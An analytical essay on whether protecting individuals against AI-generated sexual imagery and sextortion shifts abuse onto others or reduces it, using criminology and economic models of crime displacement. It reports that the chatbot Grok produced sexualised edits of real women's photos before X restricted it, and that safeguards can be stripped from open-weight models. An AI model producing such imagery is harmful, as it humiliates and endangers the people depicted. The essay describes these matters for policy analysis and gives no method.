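# Does hardening individual targets against AI-enabled abuse displace harm or reduce it?

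## What is being protected, against whom, and what displacement means

Generative AI lets people with no editing skill make sexual images of someone they know or a stranger, and use them to humiliate that person or demand money. Much of the response is hardening, meaning any measure that makes a particular person harder, more expensive or less rewarding to abuse. Families close their profiles to strangers, social networks restrict who can message whom, and AI companies build their systems to refuse abusive requests. A measure can protect the person who adopts it without lowering the number of people harmed, because an offender may get around it or pick someone else. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning abuse that occurs elsewhere or in another form because a measure blocked it. They have studied it for about fifty years, mostly in burglary, car theft and street crime.

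Suppose a seventeen-year-old has a public Instagram account. According to Meta, anyone can see the photos, even without an Instagram account. An extortionist can find a face there to put on a fake nude and a list of friends who could receive it. If the teenager makes the account private before the extortionist writes, only approved followers can see the photos and the lists of followers and followed accounts. The extortionist may then write to a classmate whose account is still public, or may find a few more private accounts at the school and give up. The teenager is equally safe either way and will never know which happened. But the class has one fewer victim only if the extortionist gives up instead of moving on to the classmate.

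### Humiliation and extortion

AI-made sexual images are used mainly for harassment and extortion. FOX 10 Phoenix, in *FBI warn against AI-generated deepfake content created for sextortion schemes*, quoted the bureau's warning that offenders circulate altered pictures "for the purpose of harassing victims or sextortion schemes". A measure that stops a harasser may not stop an extortionist, and vice versa.

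The harassment consists of making or sharing non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), meaning sexualised AI images of a real person who did not agree to them. Many of these images come from nudify tools, which are apps and sites that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 such sites in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It found sexual gratification among the motives but gave more weight to control, power and the wish to degrade the target in public. On X, users typically asked the chatbot Grok for such edits in comments beneath photos that women had posted themselves. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *Traces of Abuse* that partners and former partners most commonly commit image-based sexual abuse, a wider category that includes real pictures. Someone who wants to shame a former girlfriend gains little from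 a picture of another person.

Financial sextortion means demanding money under threat of releasing real or fabricated intimate images. According to an alert from the UK's National Crime Agency, an unfamiliar account usually makes contact and the conversation quickly turns sexual. The offender then moves it to an encrypted messaging app, obtains a picture or claims to have hacked one, and demands money or gift cards. In *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’*, counsellors tell the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, that they hear from children who fear the pictures will reach friends, family or their school. The threat depends on exposing the victim to people they know, so the contact list matters to the extortionist about as much as the picture does.

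Until recently, both kinds of abuse required either a real intimate picture or considerable time and skill with photo-editing software. Wyss and colleagues compare how a sextortion case ran before generative AI with how it can run now. In the older version, two people meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging app and exchange explicit pictures before one threatens the other. In the newer version, the offender takes a photo from a public profile, generates the explicit image and opens with the threat. The offender no longer needs to win the victim's trust, and no longer leaves many of the traces that police might have used to identify them. As far as Wyss and colleagues know, the demand for payment has not changed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that most nudify tools need only one uploaded picture and that some charge as little as a dollar per image. The *International AI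 Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that accessible tools have made it substantially easier to produce harmful synthetic content at scale.

A person who has never taken an intimate photo can still be threatened with the release of a fake one. In July 2026 the National Crime Agency described a gang that copied pupils' photos from a British school's website, made more than 100 sexual images from them and tried to blackmail the school. The pupils had had no contact with the gang, and their own privacy settings would not have helped, because the school had published the photos. Such attacks on whole schools are still extremely rare, according to The Key's *School websites*, a guide for school leaders. Offenders also still use older methods. The FBI warned in 2026 of offenders who break into social media and other personal accounts, steal real intimate pictures and sell them.

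### Three kinds of hardening

Privacy lockdown is hardening by the person at risk, or by a parent on a child's behalf. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Stopping AI Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a guide it wrote with the National Crime Agency, advises parents to make profiles private, share pictures only with a group of close friends, review old posts and ask relatives to take photos down. These steps keep source photos from offenders. Meta's *Combating sextortion and intimate image abuse* points out that a private account also hides the friend and follower lists that extortionists use to pressure victims. A private account cannot retrieve a photo that somebody has already copied, and it offers little protection against an offender who is already an approved follower, as a former partner or classmate may well be.

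Platform friction covers the obstacles that a site or service adds, such as message limits, warnings, removals, bans and closure. It mainly affects contact and distribution. Meta's *Our New Education Campaign to Help Protect Teens From Sextortion Scams* (2024) describes several examples. When an account shows signs of scamming, such as being very new, Instagram either blocks its requests to follow teenagers or sends them to a spam folder. It also hides other people's follower lists from that account, along with the lists of who liked a post and who appears in a photo. Meta blurs suspected nudity in private messages, by default for under-18s, and was testing notices that tell teenagers when they may be talking to someone in another country. Once an image exists, the person depicted, or a parent, can use a service such as StopNCII or Take It Down to compute a numerical fingerprint of it. The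 image stays on the owner's device, and participating companies use the fingerprint to detect or block copies.

The boundary with privacy lockdown is not sharp. Meta automatically makes younger teenagers' accounts private, while adults have to remember to change the setting themselves.

Model refusal acts when an image is being made: the AI system declines an abusive request, or its developer has technically blocked it from carrying one out. In January 2026, after a global outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers, the German broadcaster DW reported. Refusal has since become a legal duty in the European Union, where a ban under the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification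 apps starts applying* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may no longer place AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such sexualised images, for instance safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban also forbids anyone to market or use a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

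Refusal does nothing about real pictures, and it cannot be enforced on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that users can strip the safeguards from such models, and that no central provider then restricts what they do with them.

### Where blocked abuse can go

Criminologists usually list six ways crime can move. Smith, Wolanin and Worthington (2003), in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, worked through all six for online crime, though they acknowledged having no measurements of it at the time. The list below applies the six to AI-enabled abuse and keeps one of their examples.

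- Place: an extortionist who finds most British teenagers' accounts closed starts writing to teenagers in a country where fewer people lock them.
- Time: a fraudster debits a company's account at night, when nobody is there to take a verification call. Smith and colleagues thought this kind of shift unlikely online, where most services never close.
- Target: the extortionist writes to the classmate. This is target displacement, a move to a different and usually less protected victim.
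- Tactic: a user whose request a mainstream chatbot declines takes the same photo to a nudify site. Movement to another site, app or model is tool displacement, which criminologists file under tactics.
- Offence: someone who can no longer generate a fake breaks into an account to steal a real picture. The FBI describes such thefts but does not attribute them to any shift away from fakes.
- Offender: a platform bans one group of scammers and new recruits take over the work. The 800 Facebook groups and 820 accounts that Meta removed in a single week of October 2024 had been trying to recruit and train new sextortionists.

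The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police, would exclude the last item on the list. It defines displacement as a change that offenders make so that they can keep offending, and a newcomer who fills a vacancy has made no such change. The guide calls this replacement, though the label does not affect the number of victims.

The main concern with privacy lockdown is target displacement, and with model refusal it is tool displacement. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that criminologists have observed these two forms, movement between victims and between methods, far less often than movement between places.

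Crime can also fall among people or places that a protective measure did not cover. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). In one of their examples, which is close to online harassment, annoying calls fell by about 20% after telephone companies introduced Caller-ID in parts of New Jersey, although only 1 to 2% of customers had the device. Callers could not tell which households had one. Clarke and Weisburd also describe offenders who give up on unprotected targets because the reward is no longer worth the effort of finding a good one. An extortionist who abandons a whole school after meeting a few closed profiles would be an example, and a classmate with a public account would benefit too.

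### Partial, complete and worse than complete

Small numbers make the possibilities easier to compare. Imagine a school year of 200 pupils, all with public profiles, in which extortionists claim ten victims annually. Half the pupils then go private. Before the change five of the ten victims would have come from that half, and to keep the sums simple the private setting protects perfectly. The total now depends on what happens to the pupils who did nothing:

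| Outcome | Victims, private half | Victims, public half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes private | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No displacement | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial displacement | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Complete displacement | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Worse than complete | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Diffusion of benefits | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The net gain is the number of cases blocked minus the number that reappear elsewhere. With partial displacement, if a school's measure blocks five cases and two reappear against other pupils, there are three fewer victims than before. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a fall of 100 crimes in one area and a rise of 50 in another, a net reduction of 50. Evidence that some abuse moved therefore doesn't show that hardening failed. But the two pupils would otherwise have escaped harm, and the school may find that hard to explain to their parents, even though there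 are fewer victims overall.

In every row after the first, the private half has no victims. Anyone who compared private with public accounts would conclude that privacy works, and the contrast would look strongest in the row where the total had gone up. Privacy does protect the individual in all these cases, but the comparison cannot show total victimisation, which is the number of people harmed across all targets, platforms and tools, weighted by severity where possible.

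Weighting cases by harm can reverse a result. If each of the two displaced cases did two and a half times the usual harm, for example because the new victims were younger or the extortionist more brutal, the total harm in the partial row would be the same as with no hardening. Criminologists call displacement malign when it makes matters worse, whether through more crimes, graver ones or more vulnerable victims, and benign when the crimes that reappear do less harm than those the measure prevented.

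Complete displacement does happen. Britain required steering-column locks in all new cars from 1970, and new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. The overall theft rate stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. *Step 49*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run. The case closely resembles that of the private profile, since the lock protected its owner but left easy alternatives on the same street. The Center's *Step 12* says that offenders who do move tend to choose whatever most resembles what they lost, because that change is the easiest to make. Online, the nearest substitute may be the next person on a list.

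### Three positions

Some hold that hardening mostly moves harm to other people, because offenders blocked from one person or tool will use another. Others hold that it mostly reduces harm, because many offenders will not take the extra trouble and their returns fall as protection spreads. Still others argue that hardening burdens victims and should not be the main defence, whatever its effect on total harm, and that companies and governments ought to stop the abuse at its source. The children's charity NSPCC leans this way in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), where it urges the government to hold AI companies accountable for building in strong protections. People who hold this view object to relying on privacy lockdown but want more model refusal.

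The disagreement turns largely on four questions of fact:

- Can offenders see who is protected? If they can, they can steer towards those who are not.
- Does the offender want one person, or anyone who will pay? The FBI describes both sorts among those who steal intimate pictures, some pursuing specific individuals and others "general targets of opportunity".
- Do offenders give up or move when a site closes or becomes harder to use?
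- Do refusals by mainstream AI models stop abuse, or send it to other tools?

All four share a measurement problem, because no one can settle the argument about totals without a way to tell whether total victimisation fell.

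## The view that hardening mostly moves harm to other people

Economists who study locks, alarms and security guards have worked out this view in most detail. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, illustrates it with a thief in a crowded car park who passes over a car with a visible anti-theft device and takes an unprotected one. A textbook by Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen states that "Redistributing crime has no net social benefit." Economists class spending on such precautions as rent-seeking, which means using resources to shift a loss onto someone else without reducing it. On that reasoning, society is worse off by the cost of the device.

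The makers of The Club, a brightly coloured bar that locks a steering wheel, used the same reasoning in their advertising. They told drivers that thieves would leave their car alone when there were "so many others in the parking lot that don't have anything".

Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, argued that one household's reasons for protecting itself can differ from those of households as a group. According to Collett-Schmitt's summary of the argument in *Alarming Behavior*, a 2008 dissertation on burglar alarms, criminals probably gain less than their victims lose. When each household pushes crime towards the next one, too many households buy protection. Clotfelter did not model how thieves respond. This omission is important because protection might also persuade some of them to steal less.

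### Shavell's model

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, adds the thieves. The model has a large number of identical households, a large number of identical thieves and no police. Each household chooses a level of precautions, x, which is easiest to think of as money spent. A thief who gets in takes s(x), which falls as x rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each thief chooses how much effort, e, to put into stealing. One unit of effort gets a thief into one house, and the effort has a cost, c(e), that climbs faster the more houses the thief enters. The thief's takings, less the trouble of getting them, are:

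e·s(x) − c(e)

A thief keeps entering houses until s(x), the gain from the next house, equals the cost of one more unit of effort. If all households take more precautions, each house yields less and thieves stop sooner. If t thieves each enter e houses in a town of h households, the chance that a thief enters any given house is p = (t/h)·e. For example, if ten thieves each enter three houses a year in a town of 300 households, each household has a 10% chance of a break-in that year.

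Each household tries to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, p·s(x) + x. A safe hidden in a bedroom will not keep a burglar out, but a burglar who gets in will leave with less. This benefit is loss reduction (Shavell's term is "theft reduction"). A household that can only take hidden precautions treats p as fixed and spends until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected loss:

−p·s′(x) = 1

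Here s′(x) is the change in the thief's haul from one more dollar of precautions.

Iron bars on a window have a further benefit, because a burglar can see them from the street and choose another house. Shavell calls this the diversion effect. A household's risk now depends on its own precautions, x, and on everybody else's, x′, so Shavell writes it as p(x|x′). The household spends until:

−p₁(x|x′)·s(x) − p(x|x′)·s′(x) = 1

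The first term is the diversion effect, which is the fall in the household's own risk from one more dollar spent on bars, multiplied by what a burglar would have taken. The second term is loss reduction again. Because visible precautions give households two reasons to spend instead of one, households spend more on them than on hidden ones.

Now suppose that the households meet and agree on one level for everybody. Nobody can divert a burglar to a neighbour who has the same bars, so the diversion effect disappears. But every house now yields less, thieves put in less effort, and p itself falls. This is the deterrence effect. The level that suits the households as a group satisfies:

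−p′(x)·s(x) − p(x)·s′(x) = 1

A household acting alone benefits just as much from sending a burglary next door as from preventing it. It ignores the deterrence effect, because one set of bars hardly alters what thieves can expect to earn across the town. It therefore spends too much on visible protection if the diversion effect is larger than the deterrence effect, and too little if it is smaller.

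Some invented figures, leaving loss reduction aside, show how hardening can benefit one household but leave its street worse off. Each of the street's 91 houses has a 10% chance a year of losing $1,000 to burglary. One household puts up bars at $60 a year. Burglars can see the bars and nearly always go elsewhere, so the household's risk drops to 1% and its expected loss falls from $100 to $10. After paying for the bars, it is $30 a year better off. But the burglars are still active, and the nine percentage points of risk are spread over the other 90 houses, a tenth of a point each. That costs each neighbour an expected $1 a year, which is too little to notice, but the total is $90, the same amount the first household saved before paying for the bars. The street as a whole is therefore worse off by the $60 a year spent on them.

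The neighbours have the same reason to buy bars. Suppose burglary falls by half once they all have them, as in one of Shavell's illustrations. Each household then has an expected loss of $50 and has paid $60 for bars, for a total cost of $110, compared with an expected loss of $100 before anyone bought bars. Yet no household wants to be the first to take its bars down, because burglars would then target that house.

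Now suppose the opposite, that burglars can barely see the protection from the street. A household that buys it alone for $40 cuts its risk only from 10% to 8% and saves $20 in expected losses, so no household deciding for itself buys it. If all 91 households bought it, burglars would learn from experience that the street was a poor target, the risk would halve, and each household would save $50 for its $40.

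The diversion effect therefore depends heavily on how well thieves can observe precautions. Shavell notes that it grows without limit as their observations become more exact and shrinks towards zero as they become less exact. This is why Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, looked for benefits to other drivers from a hidden car tracker.

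Hotte and van Ypersele (2008), in *Individual protection against property crime*, are less equivocal than Shavell about visible protection and conclude that it always leaves other people worse off. Thieves spend less effort on the owner, but they earn as much as before per unit of effort they spend there. Their earlier working paper, van Ypersele and Hotte (2005), *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, adds that when protection is visible, a general fall in the returns to crime makes an individual victim worse off, presumably because thieves who earn less elsewhere find that victim more attractive. In the earlier example of the school, each account someone else closes would make the classmate with the public profile a slightly more attractive target.

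### Where humiliation differs from theft

Shavell's measure of social loss needs changing before it can be applied to sexual abuse, because Shavell treats theft as a transfer in which the thief gains the television that the victim loses. Society loses only what households spend on precautions and the effort that thieves put into stealing. Loss reduction therefore has no social value, since a safe only affects who ends up with the jewellery. Deterrence has social value because it saves thieves' effort. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $1,000 theft by ten percentage points is worth $100 to the household. Shavell shows that it is also worth $100 to society, because a thief who keeps stealing until it is no longer profitable must have put about $1,000 of effort into the last theft.

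When classmates pass round a fake nude of a girl, her loss is nobody's gain. The boy who made the picture may have enjoyed doing it, but his enjoyment should not offset her distress. Shavell allows for such losses in a footnote. Anyone who counts the loss itself as a social cost, and leaves out the thieves' effort, should use the goal the households adopted at their meeting, to minimise p·s(x) + x. Clotfelter had judged protection by victims' welfare from the start.

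With that goal, two of Shavell's results still hold. People acting alone take too few hidden precautions, and they may take too many or too few visible ones. Shavell also found that victims as a group would protect themselves more than is good for society, but that result depends on giving loss reduction no value. In sextortion, reducing loss has a lot of value because the victim's fear, unlike the money handed over, is not a transfer in Shavell's sense. A teenager who has hidden a friend list has less to fear if an extortionist threatens them anyway, and nobody else is worse off as a result.

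Another difficulty is that s(x) stands for both what the victim loses and what the thief gains. In sextortion the two can differ greatly. A boy may be terrified by a demand for a small gift card, and a measure that stops him from paying will cut the extortionist's income without necessarily making the boy less afraid. Because deterrence depends on the offender's income and loss reduction depends on the victim's suffering, a measure can do well on one and badly on the other.

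Shavell also assumes that households are identical, so a theft does the same harm whichever one it hits. Mikos thinks the standard view is wrong on this point, because the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. A displaced crime may therefore hit someone whom it hurts less, and total harm can fall even if the number of crimes stays the same. Mikos says that lack of money and poor information, among other things, could undermine this argument. Poor information seems a real concern with children, since a teenager whose parents know little about privacy settings may be more likely to have an open profile and no better able to cope with a threat.

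### Guards, alarms and poorer neighbourhoods

Italian banks provide some of the best evidence for displacement. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses data on each branch's location, the dates of attempted robberies between 2000 and 2009, and when the branch hired or dismissed a security guard. The average branch faced a 7% chance of an attempted robbery each year. A uniformed guard lowered a branch's own risk by 35 to 40%, but more than half of that reduction was immediately offset by an increase in robberies at nearby branches without guards. Nearby branches with guards saw no increase. The overall reduction was therefore less than half of the reduction at the guarded branch, and it may have been smaller still if some robbers went farther away.

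The evidence on burglar alarms is harder to interpret. Collett-Schmitt found that burglary rates in American counties fell only slightly as alarms became more common. This could mean that alarms deterred many burglars but diverted nearly as many to other houses, or that they did little of either. Collett-Schmitt acknowledges that the county figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Displacement may also do the most harm to people with less money. Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele (2022) report that break-in rates in Canadian neighbourhoods below the median income were 35% higher than in those above it, while alarms were about 30 to 35% more common among households with above-median incomes. They explain the pattern as a contest in which a household's safety depends on being better protected than its neighbours. Burglars can move between neighbourhoods, so heavy protection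 in a rich one may make a poor one more attractive. But their model assumes a fixed number of criminals in the city, so protection can only move crime around. The model's ability to reproduce the Canadian pattern is therefore not evidence that deterrence is weak.

These economists object to protection that some people have and others visibly lack, not to protection as such, and the remedy may be more protection. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni point out that each new guard makes a guard more valuable to the banks still without one, so a town can end up with few guards or many, and either number may be wrong. They suggest requiring guards in dense cities and restricting them in sparse rural areas. De Meza and Gould (1992), as summarised by Collett-Schmitt, concluded that either every household should have an alarm or none should.

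A default setting on a social network works roughly like a requirement on banks. When Meta automatically makes younger teenagers' accounts private, an extortionist who finds one account closed has far fewer open accounts of teenagers that age to try instead. Advice to parents protects only the children whose parents follow it. Even a default removes only the nearest substitute targets, because adults and users of other platforms remain exposed.

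### Why the internet might make it worse

According to Mikos, precautions are likely to displace crime when victims are interchangeable to the offender, only some of them take the precaution, the offender can tell which ones do, and switching to another victim is easy. Mikos acknowledges that some crimes do not meet the first condition. For example, a husband prevented from beating his estranged wife is unlikely to look for another victim.

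Financial sextortion seems to meet the conditions better than car theft does. An extortionist can reach the next person without travelling, by opening another profile, and can replace a banned account. The supply of strangers with public photos is practically endless, so only time limits the extortionist. Someone who can write to 200 people a day will still do so after a tenth of teenagers have closed their profiles, as long as closed profiles are easy to spot and skip.

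In 2003, Smith and colleagues predicted similar problems for electronic crime. They expected offenders to look for countries with weak security, and cited a suggestion that chip cards in Britain might send card fraudsters to countries such as Australia that still relied on magnetic stripes. Offenders might also go "jurisdiction shopping" for light penalties or missing extradition treaties. The Philippines could not prosecute the man alleged to have released the Love Bug virus, because its law against hacking took effect only after the virus was released. Smith and colleagues also thought that better security at large organisations would turn offenders towards small firms and individuals, who could not afford the software that banks used to spot suspicious transactions. They expected hackers to share news of each blocked method in chat rooms, where others could find a way round it.

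The argument also applies to tools. When a mainstream chatbot refuses a request, an offender can switch to another tool that will do the job, so the refusal adds only the money and time needed to switch. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some nudify sites charge a dollar per image. For an offender who turns to one of these sites, the refusal adds a dollar per image and the time it takes to find the site.

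All of this shows that offenders can easily move, but not that they do. Smith and colleagues noted that studies of burglary, car theft and vandalism had seldom found displacement, and that when it did occur, it usually did not cancel the gains. Their own examples are mixed. In Switzerland, better security protected the banks that installed it but did not reduce the total number of bank robberies. In Canada, fraud with counterfeit credit cards rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. Two criminologists checked whether people who used to alter stolen cards had switched to counterfeiting as new equipment made it easier, and found that they had not. The counterfeiters were different people, with specialised skills such as making holograms. Smith and colleagues concluded that a new opportunity is not enough without people who have the skills and contacts to use it. That is less reassuring about nudify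 sites, which require hardly any skill, than about organised extortion, where someone also has to collect the money.

Displacement can be less likely when writing to a stranger takes almost no effort. The extortionist then has little reason to choose between the seventeen-year-old and the classmate, and may already have written to both. In that case, closing one account spares one victim without sending anyone to the other. The abuse moves only if closing the account frees up something the extortionist was short of, most likely the hours spent working on people who reply.

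## The view that hardening mostly reduces harm

Many criminologists think that real offenders have fewer options than the thieves in economists' models, who always have another house to try. An offender who meets an obstacle needs an alternative that offers a similar reward, takes little extra effort or risk, and uses skills they already have. If they cannot find one, they may commit fewer crimes or stop.

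British government researchers began to make this case in the 1970s, when most criminologists explained crime by upbringing, poverty or personality. According to Clarke and Weisburd, the older theory implied that circumstances shape the pattern of crime while motives determine the amount. A lock would then change only which house a burglar enters. The newer approach, situational crime prevention, treats easy opportunities as a cause of crime in their own right and tries to remove them. Its supporters sometimes argue that if crime would rise in a country that took away all its locks, passwords and security guards, some of that protection must be keeping crime down now, so displacement cannot always be complete.

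### What a substitute has to offer

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that make an offence attractive or feasible to a particular person, such as the kind of reward, the risk of arrest and the skill required. Offenders who are blocked from one offence move most readily to others that share these features. Predicting displacement therefore requires comparing a specific offence with its likely substitutes, rather than relying on a general belief that criminals are determined.

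Motorcycle theft in Germany is a standard example. Thefts fell sharply after the authorities began enforcing helmet laws, because people who steal motorcycles on impulse seldom have a helmet and are easy to spot without one. Clarke and Weisburd report no substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles. They suggest that neither is as thrilling as a motorcycle, that cars may be harder to steal, and that bicycles are less practical transport. They also cite the removal of poisonous gas from British homes, after which suicides by gas almost disappeared without a large shift to other methods. That case does not involve crime, but it impressed criminologists because the motive is so strong.

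Offenders' own accounts fit the theory fairly well. In interviews published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. In London's Finsbury Park, the authorities closed streets and stepped up policing to break up a prostitution market. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, many of the women had seen the work as a fairly easy way to make a living, and many seem to have given it up when it became harder. Some recruits to sextortion groups may feel the same way about extortion, though unlike the women in Finsbury Park, they can work from a phone at home.

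Some displacement is consistent with the theory. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals, drug addicts and people who offend for money are likely to look for another way, while casual offenders and those who act out of emotion are less likely to. By that reasoning, financial extortionists are among the most likely to move, and a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate because the app is already on his phone is among the least. The guide gives the example of teenagers who buy alcohol at a shop known for serving them. If the police shut the shop, the teenagers are unlikely to try the next one, since most shops refuse minors and they may not know which ones don't. A boy who loses access to a nudify tool may be in a similar position, although he can find another tool with a search engine much faster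 than the teenagers could find another shop that would serve them.

Displacement also requires a good substitute target, and whether one remains depends on how many targets the measure covers. In Britain in the 1970s, only new cars were fitted with steering locks, so thieves could turn to older ones. Germany, which had introduced its rules in 1961, put locks on both old and new cars, and car theft there fell at once and stayed down. Webb, a Home Office researcher, compared Germany, Britain and the United States and concluded that the locks had helped to control vehicle theft for long periods in all three. Differences in the pattern of theft depended partly on how quickly the locks spread and which vehicles remained unprotected. The shift to older cars in Britain therefore seems to owe more to the slow replacement of those cars than to the determination of thieves.

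### How protection can reach people who lack it

Clarke and Weisburd describe two ways a measure can benefit people it does not cover. The first is that offenders overestimate their chance of getting caught, which they call deterrence, a narrower sense of the word than in Shavell's model. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Staff had taken a camera bus round the local schools, and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests, but the children did not know how many buses had them. A university in southern England had a similar result with a camera that covered three of its four car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 the year before to 65 the year after, and they fell just as much in the fourth car park, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented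 Policing.

The second way is discouragement. An extortionist who came across a few closed profiles at a school would lose interest and abandon the school. Many homes on a British housing estate had gas and electricity meters that took coins, and burglars broke in to empty them. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate. Burglars had been able to pick a house at random and expect to find cash, because nearly every home had a coin meter, but now they risked breaking in and finding nothing.

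Discouragement should matter more than deterrence for sextortion, because an extortionist working from another country may have little fear of arrest. If an extortionist spends an hour on each teenager before finding out whether there is a friend list to use as a threat, and one teenager in ten has hidden the list, each usable target takes about 67 minutes. If half have hidden it, each takes two hours. As more teenagers hide their lists, the money eventually stops justifying the time. This reasoning fails if extortionists can easily spot hidden lists and skip those teenagers.

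Benefits that rest on a mistaken belief may not last. Clarke and Weisburd point out that some campaigns against drink-driving lost their effect when drivers learned that the risk of arrest was lower than they had thought. Discouragement may last longer, because the burglar who finds no coins has judged the odds correctly.

### Counting the cases

Several groups of criminologists have reviewed the published evaluations to see how often crime moved and how often benefits spread. An early Dutch review of 55 studies from around the world found no sign of displacement in 22. In the other 33, only part of the crime seems to have moved, and the crimes displaced never equaled the crimes prevented.

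Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, carried out the review that criminologists cite most often in this debate. They started from more than 200 evaluations of situational measures such as better locks, cameras and controls on access. In 102 of these the evaluators had looked for displacement or diffusion, or had published enough to let someone else look. Many had checked several areas or several kinds of crime, which gave 574 observations in all. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide breaks down all but two of them by type:

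| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

These percentages show how often something moved but not how much. To measure the amount, Guerette and Bowers needed crime counts from the protected area, the area around it and a comparison area, and only 13 studies supplied them. They compared the change in the surrounding area with the change in the protected area using a ratio called the displacement quotient. Where crime moved to the surrounding area, the increase there was on average smaller than the fall in the protected area, so the measures still prevented crime overall.

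The percentages are also less precise than they look, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat them as a general guide. According to its *Appendix A*, two people independently judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a weaker test than showing that the measure caused the change. Many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without publishing supporting data.

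Guerette and Bowers left out targeted policing, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. A later review of 44 policing evaluations fills this gap. Sixteen of them had figures that the reviewers could pool, and for each one they calculated:

(crimes before in the policed area × crimes after in the comparison area) ÷ (crimes after in the policed area × crimes before in the comparison area)

If crime in the policed area drops from 100 to 80 while the comparison area stays at 100, the result is 1.25. Anything above 1 means that crime fell relative to the comparison area. Some evaluations had several sets of figures, so the reviewers calculated one average using the most favourable sets and another using the least favourable. The averages for the policed areas were 1.39 and 1.15, which means that crime was about 28% lower on the most favourable figures, and 13% lower on the least favourable, than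 if it had followed the trend in the comparison areas.

The reviewers then did the same for the surrounding areas, where displacement would push the result below 1. The averages were 1.14 and 1.04, or falls in crime of about 12% and 4%, and the smaller fall could easily be due to chance. On average, then, crime had not moved to the surrounding areas. But this supports hardening less than it supports policing, because police who arrest an offender also protect the neighbouring streets, while a lock or a privacy setting does not.

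Displaced crime might also move beyond the streets that researchers usually check. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) addresses this by reviewing 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas. In the 20 studies with enough data to pool, crime fell significantly, and there was no significant evidence of displacement or diffusion of benefits.

### Why 91% and 55% are not comparable

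CREST looked at peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some form of it. Of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement.

Those figures do not support that conclusion, because the two percentages come from different groups of studies. Evaluators routinely check for displacement because it is the first objection a sceptic will raise, but they have had less reason to check for diffusion. Clarke and Weisburd remarked in 1994 that researchers had only ever come across it by accident. If evaluators measure diffusion only after noticing that crime has fallen nearby, nearly every study that measures it will find it.

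The 44 policing evaluations show how much difference this can make. Nineteen reported diffusion, two reported none, and for the other 23 the answer is unknown, mostly because nobody had looked. Diffusion appeared in 90% of the evaluations with an answer, almost the same as CREST's figure, but in only 43% of all the evaluations. Displacement appeared in 39%. The true rate of diffusion could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, depending on what happened in the 23 unknown cases.

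CREST's 55% has a different weakness, because it includes every study in which any crime moved. A scheme that prevented 100 burglaries and displaced two would count the same as one that displaced 90. CREST notes that too few studies compare the harm prevented with the harm caused, and that many of the studies lacked random assignment, which makes it hard to tell whether the measure was responsible for either effect.

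### From streets to accounts and apps

Nearly half of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review concern movement from one place to another, usually to nearby streets. This is the only category in which diffusion was more common than displacement. The remaining 300 observations show displacement in 28% of cases and diffusion in 17%. Online, the important moves are to another victim or another tool, and the observations on targets and tactics together show displacement in 29% of cases and diffusion in 19%. The overall balance between displacement and diffusion, which people often quote against the sceptics, therefore depends on the kind of movement that matters least for AI-enabled abuse.

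This doesn't show that hardening fails online. The figures for targets and tactics come from 129 loosely coded observations, and evaluators may have looked for displacement mainly where they already suspected it. Even if the figures are accurate, most observations showed no sign of displacement.

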